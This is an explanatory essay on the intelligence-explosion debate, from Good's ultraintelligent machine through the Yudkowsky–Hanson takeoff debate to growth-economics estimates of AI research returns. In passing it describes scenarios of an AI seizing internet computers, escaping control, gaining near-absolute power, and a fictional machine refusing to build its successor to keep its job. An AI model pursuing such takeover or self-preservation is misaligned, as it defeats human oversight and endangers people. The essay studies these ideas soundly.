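# The intelligence explosion: Good's ultraintelligent machine and the debate over recursive self-improvement

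## Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that comes from machines improving machines. The idea underlies much of the debate over how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) could go from matching people to far surpassing them. Its standard statement is a single paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that ever better machines would follow.

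During the Second World War, Good broke German ciphers at Bletchley Park, partly as the main statistician in a team under Alan Turing. Banks noted in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996) that statisticians know him chiefly as a pioneer of Bayesian methods, which treat probabilities as degrees of belief that a reasoner revises with new evidence. The 1965 paper grew out of talks he gave at a Los Angeles conference in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. Most of it concerns a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings.

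Later writers added terms that Good did not have. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, including their ability to make further improvements. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI; it is "fast", "hard" or "FOOM" if it takes days to months, and "slow" if it takes years or more. "Explosion" still has no precise meaning. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separates three senses of the near-synonym "singularity". Some people mean any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results, and some mean intelligence and speed going to infinity. Chalmers means Good's mechanism, whether or not anything goes to infinity. A later critique, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, also requires general intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate and the acceleration to produce a break in human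 history. Good drew no growth curve, so we cannot tell from his paper which of these he had in mind.

### The argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

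The step from "better than people can design" to "better than itself" is easy to miss, and Chalmers spells it out. Suppose people design the first such machine. It is a better designer than they are, so it can design something more intelligent than the best machine they could produce. Its own design is among the things they could produce. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to that machine in turn. (There is a wrinkle here: Good compared the machine with any one person, while people usually design complicated machines in large groups.)

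Good anticipated the objection that a machine might not want to design its successor. In a science fiction story he had read, a machine refuses to do so because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

His argument also requires people to build a first machine that is already well above the human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky's later "seed AI" would not have to start that high, because it begins rewriting its own design while still below human level. Good supported this step with a guess about cost. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought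 it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

Good gave no calculation for the factor of two, but a 1962 passage, reprinted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of early AI forecasts, gives some idea of his reasoning. He supposed that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a human baby would cost many times more, and matching the baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. This implies that the whole human range covers only a small part of the scale of intelligence. If that is wrong, getting from a human-level machine to one that sets off an explosion could be slow and expensive.

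### What quotations of Good usually omit

Most people know Good's paper from the one paragraph, often without its last clause. Even Chalmers's quotation stops just before the proviso about docility. The proviso is strange because it makes human control depend on advice from the machine under control. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the word "singularity", thought Good had not faced up to this. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) credited him with capturing the essence of the runaway but objected that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

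Most quotations also omit the paper's first sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good did not name the danger the machine would avert. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote a book on AI risk, connects the sentence with the Cold War and with Good's experience of machines helping to win the Second World War. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat interprets Good as believing that only better thinking could save people from problems such as the nuclear arms race. This is plausible, but it is Barrat's inference.

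Good was less certain about the machine's worth than his opening suggests. He took an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, used that sum as a unit, and proposed that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain". The machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but it might also make the race redundant. He reckoned that simulating all the neurons of a brain, at ten dollars each, might cost a hundred billion dollars, and doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a keynes.

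Good predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a very large artificial neural network, a web of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. It would perform an enormous number of operations in parallel and use ordinary language with ease. It would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, so its builders would not have to solve every problem of meaning beforehand. Much of this forecast has held up. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks that handle language fluently, and developers train them partly by reinforcement. Good also suggested that the artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters, which has not happened.

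### Good's dates and his later doubts

Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Muehlhauser collects this and Good's other forecasts. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. All of these dates passed without such a machine. The failed forecasts are evidence that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but they have no bearing on what would happen once somebody had built it.

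Barrat reports that Good later changed his mind about the opening sentence. When the IEEE Computer Society gave Good an award in 1998, he supplied a biographical note, written in the third person, that nobody read out at the ceremony. Good's former assistant Leslie Pendleton gave Barrat a copy. In the passage Barrat quotes, Good "now suspects" that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thinks international competition will make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compares people to lemmings.

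The report rests on one document and one author, but Barrat quotes the note directly and says how he came by it, and it fits with what Good had published. Barrat presents it as a U-turn, which is too strong. In his 1959 IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good already used the word "explosion" and wrote that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His 1970 paper, *Some future social repercussions of computers*, also stresses the dangers in its abstract and proposes an association to deal with them. By 1998 he had apparently moved from being unsure whether the outcome would be good or bad to thinking it would probably be bad. In the quoted passage he doesn't withdraw his claim about the explosion itself, and a fear of machines taking over seems to presuppose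 it.

### From a better machine to an explosion

Reasoning of the same form as Good's can lead to absurd conclusions. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, recounts a parody that a teacher put to him during a discussion at Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we can teach to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. Hardly anyone would expect this to happen. Perhaps nobody can train a superteacher, or perhaps each generation of pupils gains less than the one before because human brains can absorb only so much.

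The second possibility applies equally to machines. Even if each machine can design a better one, an explosion also depends on how much better each one is. Suppose the first machine has an intelligence of 1 on some scale and its successor is 50% better. If the next gains are 25%, 12.5% and so on, each half the one before, the levels run 1.5, 1.88, 2.11, 2.24, and never pass about 2.4, even though every machine designs a better one, as Good said. If every gain were 10% instead, intelligence would grow without limit.

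| Gain at each generation | Level after 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 12.5%, … (halving) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 50%, 33%, 25%, 20%, … (shrinking more slowly) | 6 | 26 | 51 |
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 | about 13,800 |

The middle row shows that growth can be unlimited even when the gains shrink, as long as they shrink slowly enough. The early generations are also a poor guide to the later ones. The line that levels off is ahead of the steady 10% line for the first nine generations, so an observer who saw only those would wrongly expect it to stay ahead.

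How long each gain takes matters as much as how large it is. If every 10% gain takes a year, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If each gain takes 10% longer than the last, because the easy improvements are made first, intelligence rises by the same amount each year, even though each gain is still 10%. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, so that the first takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, infinitely many generations fit into four years. This is a "singularity" in the strict mathematical sense, though Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop the process at some point.

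Good wrote in 1965 that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, but he did not estimate how large each gain would be or how long each step would take. Economists have since tried to measure how quickly the returns to research diminish.

### Chalmers's missing premise

Chalmers tried to state the argument so that a sceptic would have to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a machine of at least human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision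 not to proceed.

Good's reasoning belongs to the last step, from AI+ to AI++, and here Chalmers adds what he calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In symbols, let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and let G′(x) be the intelligence of the best system that x can create. The thesis requires that whenever a is more intelligent than b,

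G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

If people can create a machine δ times as intelligent as themselves, with δ greater than 1, then by the thesis the best machine it can create is at least δ times as intelligent as the best that people could create, and so at least δ times as intelligent as itself. After n generations, the machine is at least δⁿ times as intelligent as people. With δ at 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. The halving series violates the thesis at its second step, where a designer 1.5 times as good as the first should reach 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 but reaches only 1.88.

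Given this premise, the conclusion follows as long as the premise continues to hold and nothing intervenes. Chalmers needs the premise to hold for only one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. In his illustration, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain and then a 2.5% gain, a series that stops about 21% above its start. His main reply is that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to the result. Turing, he argues, was not so very far above the average person, yet Turing's work gave rise to the computer while the average person's led to nothing of importance. This example is weaker than it looks because it compares two people facing the same problem at the same moment. An intelligence explosion involves a series of designers,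 each of whom starts where the last one stopped and may face a harder problem. Chalmers also points out, fairly, that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce some of the same effects, but this is a different route from the one Good described.

The premise also depends on how intelligence is measured. Machines that improve by 10% a generation on one scale gain a fixed number of points a generation on a logarithmic scale, where each gain is a smaller share of the total. The same machines can therefore satisfy the thesis on the first scale and violate it on the second. Chalmers answers that only scales close to our intuitive sense of intelligence should count, and that the argument can use a narrower ability instead, such as programming, that machines can apply to improving itself. An explosion in programming ability would then matter only to the extent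 that other abilities, such as scientific ability, rise with it. The thesis also includes no timescale. To conclude that AI++ will arrive soon, Chalmers adds the premise that the machines will run on much faster hardware than the human brain.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine must exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount. The argument therefore remains valid, and the dispute becomes whether such machines will keep appearing. Chalmers agreed that this was the key issue and that he had no conclusive argument. Twenty-six commentaries on his article had appeared by then, and he said he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis.

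## Yudkowsky's seed AI and his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

Good's argument requires a first machine that already surpasses every human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a lower starting point. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term "seed AI". He defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its overall design. The AI makes itself more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and repeats this until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build new hardware very quickly.

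Good's machine designs its own successor, so it has to be better than people at designing a whole machine, whereas a seed AI can begin by improving small parts of itself. Yudkowsky described a gradual handover. At first the programmers do nearly everything, while the AI tunes minor components using simple performance measures they supply. Later it does a significant share of the work, and later still it makes the same kinds of improvements as the programmers, but less well.

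Yudkowsky thought a seed AI might surpass people at programming before it matched them at anything else. Optimizing compilers, which turn human-written code into fast machine instructions, already did this better than most programmers because they never got bored. He thought an AI could also have a built-in sense for code, much as people have a sense of sight, and he compared the human programmer to a blind painter. But he expected strong effects only after the AI had some general intelligence, and he admitted that he had no idea where that threshold lay.

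By 2007 Yudkowsky had also explained why he expected the process to differ from earlier progress. Evolution improved our ancestors' brains, and human brains then accumulated knowledge. In both cases the thing doing the improving stayed roughly the same while its products accumulated, which he called weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, each gain also makes the improver more intelligent. He argued that nothing in nature works this way, so a seed AI's progress could be slower than the exponential growth of human knowledge at first and faster later.

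In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) thought it most likely that a single seed AI would become superintelligent, develop nanotechnology (manufacturing to atomic specifications) and gain, at least potentially, almost absolute physical power over the world. He expected AIs of roughly human ability to exist very briefly, if at all, and advised designers to plan for a transition to superintelligence lasting weeks or hours.

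### The case for a fast and local takeoff

In late 2008 Yudkowsky defended these ideas against Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long series of posts on the blog they then shared. The posts fill most of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Yudkowsky based his argument on optimization power, the ability of a process to steer events into a small set of target outcomes. A process that reliably hits a target containing one in a million of the possible outcomes has more optimization power than a process whose target contains one in ten. Evolution has some optimization power and human engineers have much more, but engineers apply theirs to tools and not to their own brains. If thinking takes half the time needed to design a new tool and work with existing tools takes the rest, even infinitely fast tools would only double the pace of design.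 An AI that rewrites its own thinking can speed up the thinking half as well.

Chip design gives a simple example. If human researchers double the speed of chips every eighteen months, speed grows exponentially. If the researchers themselves run on the chips, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so on paper speed becomes infinite in a finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. This assumes that each doubling requires only thought, and the same amount every time, but later doublings may be harder to find, and factories take time to build.

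Yudkowsky compared the threshold for such a process with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team assembled in Chicago in 1942. Splitting an atom releases neutrons, which may split further atoms. The average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation is called k. If k is 0.9994, a stray neutron starts a chain that dies out after an average of 1/(1 − k), or about 1,700, neutrons. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, only about a tenth of a percent higher, and the number of neutrons doubled about every two minutes until the team shut it down. For an AI, k would be the number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement leads to.

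Yudkowsky concluded from this that a self-rewriting AI's improvement would either peter out or accelerate explosively, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at just the right rate. The first project to reach explosive growth could then pull far ahead of the others before they could react.

The reactor analogy supports the idea of a threshold better than it supports a fast takeoff. The value of k determines whether the reaction grows, while the time between generations largely determines how fast. When k is 1.0006, the reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double. Generations in Fermi's pile averaged a tenth of a second because a small share of the neutrons emerge seconds late. Without these delayed neutrons, each generation would have lasted about a thousandth of a second, and the reaction would have doubled in about one second. An AI that has to wait for experiments,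 training runs or new chips could likewise be well past the threshold and still take years to pull ahead.

### Hanson's objections and Yudkowsky's replies

Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up economic growth enormously, but he doubted that one small project could do it alone. He asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists being pitched by a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. UberTool plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each round of better tools to make the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Firms have always used tools to make tools, yet none has taken over the economy this way, so Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

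Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought farming was too low a standard. If the company had something larger than farming, he saw no reason to expect a smaller effect than farming's. This is a fair reply, but the dispute then becomes whether self-rewriting AI is an innovation on that scale.

Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would improve rapidly by helping to improve each other. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Hanson considered these conditions close to ideal for UberTool, because Engelbart understood early where the most powerful invention of the century would lead and had a skilled team working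 on exactly this plan. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The team's tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, since useful tools need thousands of small insights that a large community of builders and users accumulates.

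Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's work was not recursive enough. Too little of each gain improved the team's ability to make the next one, he said, because the brains doing most of the work stayed the same. Hanson was not sure he understood this notion of "recursivity" and saw no reason why AIs should build on their own successes more than human tool-making teams do. Yudkowsky's reply explains why Engelbart failed, but it shows only that an AI might find the thousands of small insights faster, not that it could do without them.

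Hanson likewise thought that minds in general owe their abilities more to how much they know than to clever design. He praised Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering common-sense facts into a database by hand. Yudkowsky thought Hanson misunderstood what intelligence is, and that a mind with the right design could gather the knowledge for itself.

Hanson also argued from history, counting at most three occasions on which a burst of mutual improvement had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every quarter of a million years when people lived by hunting, every nine hundred years under farming, and every fifteen years under industry. Growth became roughly 250 times faster at the first change and 60 times faster at the second. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three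 months. He argued that even growth this fast would be spread across the whole economy, since no single village or firm had come to own the world after farming or industry began.

Yudkowsky preferred two older cases, in which the winner took nearly everything. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every rival form on Earth, as Hanson himself noted, and humans became far more powerful than the other apes. Both men were drawing on a handful of events with very different causes. These events show that growth can accelerate sharply, but they are too few to predict from them how widely the next gains will spread.

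Hanson therefore also listed general factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. When firms buy from one another, a winner's gains also benefit its suppliers. When information leaks, rivals copy the best design, and shared standards make the copying easier. Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than earlier changes mainly because information leaked more easily, and he expected this to continue.

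Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. AIs might differ so much in design that one project could not use another's improvements. Projects also share less when they have different values and see themselves as competing for a single prize, whereas Engelbart could give the mouse to fellow scientists. Finally, an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet could defend them against later AIs. These are good reasons to think copying might stop in a race between very capable systems, but they matter only if one project gets a large lead before its rivals have copied it.

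### What remained in dispute after 2011

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to Dai and Crowley's online guide, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The motion concerned whether first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a larger share of the world than first movers in farming and industry had. Neither disputed that machines could surpass people or that growth could become much faster.

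They still disagreed about why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky credited a modest change in the design of the brain, which suggested to him that a few improvements in an AI's design could have equally dramatic results. Hanson credited culture, which let knowledge accumulate over many generations once our ancestors could pass on what they learned. He thought a species could make that transition only once. They also differed on whether general intelligence would come from a few large discoveries or many small ones, and on whether other parties could trade with the leader and copy it fast enough to keep up.

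### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 Google's DeepMind produced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that seemed relevant to the debate. It studied no human games and used no handcrafted features, according to MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). It played against itself on four of Google's specialised chips, reached a superhuman level in three days and became the strongest version of AlphaGo up to then, with a simpler design than its predecessors.

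In his post, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. He argued that it had not needed the skill at Go that humans had accumulated over centuries, and that a single laboratory had got ahead without a market of suppliers for specialised components. If others could not match it, he thought, they lacked only the chips or the expertise to apply known ideas. The speed also impressed him, because AlphaGo Zero had not needed to redesign itself, while most of his argument in 2008 had relied on self-improvement.

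Hanson replied that computer science has produced many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks. Computers have long sorted lists and fitted statistical trends better than people can, but these tools together fell far short of general intelligence. He regarded AlphaGo Zero as another valuable tool and thought general intelligence would need many more.

Go supports a narrower conclusion than Yudkowsky drew from it. The game has exact rules and an unambiguous winner, so a program can play unlimited practice games and score them perfectly. The Go program's training was also weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's own terms, because its play improved while its learning method stayed as DeepMind had written it. Progress in other games fit Hanson's view better. After an earlier exchange between the two men about computer Go, discussion on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, turned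 to Arimaa, a board game at which a program had also recently beaten the best humans. That program gained about 400 Elo rating points in its last year of development. About two changes were worth 80 points each, a few were worth 25 to 35, and many were worth less.

### Ngo's objection and Hanson's later view

By 2021 neural networks had made rapid progress in language as well as games, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed this with Yudkowsky in a long written conversation. Ngo objected that the early work on recursive self-improvement relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction and neglected how messy such abstractions become in practice. He thought it plausible that AI would make substantial progress before any takeoff driven by self-improvement.

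Yudkowsky admitted a mistake but described it differently. He said he had concentrated on the most interesting way AI could advance, which also gave him his strongest argument against Hanson. AI had advanced and generalized earlier in a more boring way, as developers used enormous amounts of computing power for training. He said his argument about self-improvement was correct about its own subject, but other things happened first. Ngo answered that anyone who uses such an argument to predict the future also assumes that nothing else will make it less relevant, and that with this assumption included, the argument was wrong. Yudkowsky agreed, and Ngo's verdict on the 2008 forecast seems right.

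Yudkowsky still expected a sufficiently intelligent AI that escaped control to "FOOM". He said his claim had always been that self-improvement would take an already advanced AI much further, not that it would bring AI up to human generality. His earlier writings largely support this, since they treat general intelligence as a precondition for strong self-improvement. But they also describe the AI doing much of its own development while still below human level, whereas the progress he acknowledged in 2021 had come mostly from human engineers.

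Hanson has changed his position less. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical response to his 2023 restatement, quotes him as expecting the world economy to enter a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which it might double every few months or faster. He says growth has been steady in the past because most innovations are small relative to the world economy. Hanson still considers a sudden local takeoff unlikely because several improbable things would have to happen together. One system would have to find a far faster way of improving itself, the method would have to work across a wide range of tasks and keep working through enormous gains, and the system's owners would have to fail to notice anything alarming in time.

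### How the predictions compare with today's models

Today's large trained models support Yudkowsky's view that a single design can be general. One network can translate, write software and answer questions about law or medicine, without a separate tool for each. But such a network is not much like a seed AI, because its abilities are spread across billions of trained numbers that neither its developers nor the model can read as a programmer reads source code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, found no evidence that current models have the complete access to their own workings that full self-modification would require.

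Hanson was more right about the importance of accumulated knowledge than the Go result suggested. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they depend heavily on what a large community has already worked out. But they absorb it through a general learning procedure, and Cyc's hand-built approach, which Hanson had admired, contributed little. Hanson also expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, detailed computer copies of individual human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concluded that this made Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008.

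Hanson's expectation that gains would spread has held up well so far. Several companies offer models of broadly similar ability, and methods pass between them through publications, imitation and staff who change jobs. Yudkowsky can reply that no project has yet crossed the threshold at which he expected one to break away. That reply is consistent, but it also means that the current similarity between projects is little evidence of what would happen beyond the threshold.

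AI's slow progress through the human range of ability is harder for Yudkowsky to explain. In 2001 he expected near-human AI to exist very briefly, if at all. Instead, models have spent years above human level at some tasks and below it at others, while companies sold them as products.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed AI systems that revise their own answers, instructions or supporting code, and found that most stop improving quickly. When a model criticises and rewrites its own output, for example, progress levels off after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, relies on tests that people designed to identify which changes are improvements. In the reactor analogy, k is below 1 for a model working alone. The review does not measure k for a whole laboratory,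 where AI systems help write the next model's code and researchers supply experiments and outside tests.

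## Models of the returns to AI research

In 2013, five years after his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky turned the dispute into a question about returns on investment. His paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* concerns how much extra thinking ability a mind gains by applying its thinking to improving itself. According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he drew on chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, and argued that an explosion would last "months or years, or days or seconds". Researchers have since tried to narrow that range with an equation from growth economics.

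### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = θ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which for AI means how efficiently software uses computing power. E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the pace. The rate of improvement is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ (lambda), multiplied by the current level of technology raised to the power 1 minus β (beta).

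The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they get in each other's way or duplicate work, and doubling their number speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, which is the problem of diminishing returns that worried Chalmers. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the percentage growth that the same team can achieve.

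While people do the research, research effort (E) grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, E depends on software efficiency (A), because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so if λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. Researchers usually express this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, there is a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration driven by better AI software alone.

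Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling after automation takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 2 this factor is 0.71, so the doublings take 6 months, 4.2 months, 3 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into about 20 months. At r = 1 every doubling takes six months, and at r = 0.5 each takes twice as long as the one before.

| r | Time to double once | Five times (32-fold) | Ten times (about 1,000-fold) |
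|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 30 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 15.5 years | about 510 years |

A lower λ makes the acceleration weaker but does not change whether it happens. With r still at 2 but λ at 0.3, each doubling takes 0.90 times as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity after about five years.

Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that there is a limit to how intelligent real software can become, because a fixed set of computers can run only a finite number of different programs. Software also cannot improve faster than the hardware can transmit signals and implement changes. As software approaches these limits, r must fall, though nobody knows how much progress would come first.

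Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. In one example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Software improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months, before the slowdown becomes severe.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does the research. When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

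The most detailed data come from the open-source chess engine Stockfish, whose developers estimate how many rating points each update adds. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the research group Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by counting tests of proposed changes. This gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, slightly below the threshold but not clearly so. Because every test is an experiment that uses computing time, the figure may be less informative about what would happen if only the amount of thinking increased.

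Epoch AI had only average rates of improvement and counts of publishing authors for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four fields, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. Epoch AI estimated r at only about 0.25 for the whole American economy. Software research therefore seems to have unusually high returns, but these figures don't establish whether its r is above or below 1.

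Eth and Davidson were more confident. They estimated that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training language models and roughly four for running them. They compared progress in several fields with growth in the number of researchers and concluded that r was probably above 1. They also argued that efficiency figures understate progress because new software gives AI new abilities.

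In his next study, Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to include those new abilities, and their estimate of r relies heavily on judgement. They began with computer vision, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. They raised this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and to 4 to account for improvements that developers make after the main training. They then lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scale of hardware to exploit. Finally, they reduced it to 1.2 because returns worsen over time, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The first adjustment matters most, because without it the same steps would end at about 0.6. It is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

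Forethought used this range to simulate what would happen if a company replaced each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It assumed that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. It also assumed that efficiency could rise to a ceiling between a million and ten thousand trillion times the starting level, and that r would fall to zero as efficiency approached that ceiling. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. Because it attributes only half of recent progress to software, matching three years of overall progress would take six years' worth of software progress.

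The authors acknowledge that the position of the ceiling is largely guesswork. They assume that the first such system would need about ten thousand times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, and they allow for further gains from better data and learning methods. Even with such generous limits, thirty years of progress in one year would require a major new approach to AI or far larger efficiency gains. Their forecast is therefore much slower than the "days or seconds" at the fast end of Yudkowsky's range.

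### Do experiments need more computing power?

The basic equation treats research as thinking alone and omits the computing power that AI researchers need to test their ideas by training models. In a software intelligence explosion, the supply of computing power is fixed, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use it.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what it implies for AI research:

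- If the elasticity is above 1, additional thinking can make up for scarce computing power, and an explosion still requires only that r exceed 1.
- If it is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by thinking's share of research effort. With a share of one third, r would have to be above 3.
- If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires improvements to get easier to find as technology advances, in which case human researchers could eventually cause one without any help from AI.

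They estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, that suggests they can easily substitute one for the other. The first specification gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above the threshold.

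Their second specification counts only experiments close in size to a company's largest models, on the theory that small experiments may not show what works at full scale. As the largest models grew, each of these experiments became more expensive even though computing became cheaper. Under this specification, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they make the largest models and the experiments more powerful in the same proportion.

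The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used one third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below 1, when they calculated computing prices differently.

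Davidson had already replied to an earlier version of the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). That version used an elasticity of 0.7 from studies of American manufacturing. With equal weights on thinking and computing, this figure implies that even unlimited numbers of perfect AI researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Davidson called a limit below tenfold implausible, because researchers with unlimited time to think could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. He added that manufacturing studies measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones, and cover far smaller changes than an intelligence explosion would bring.

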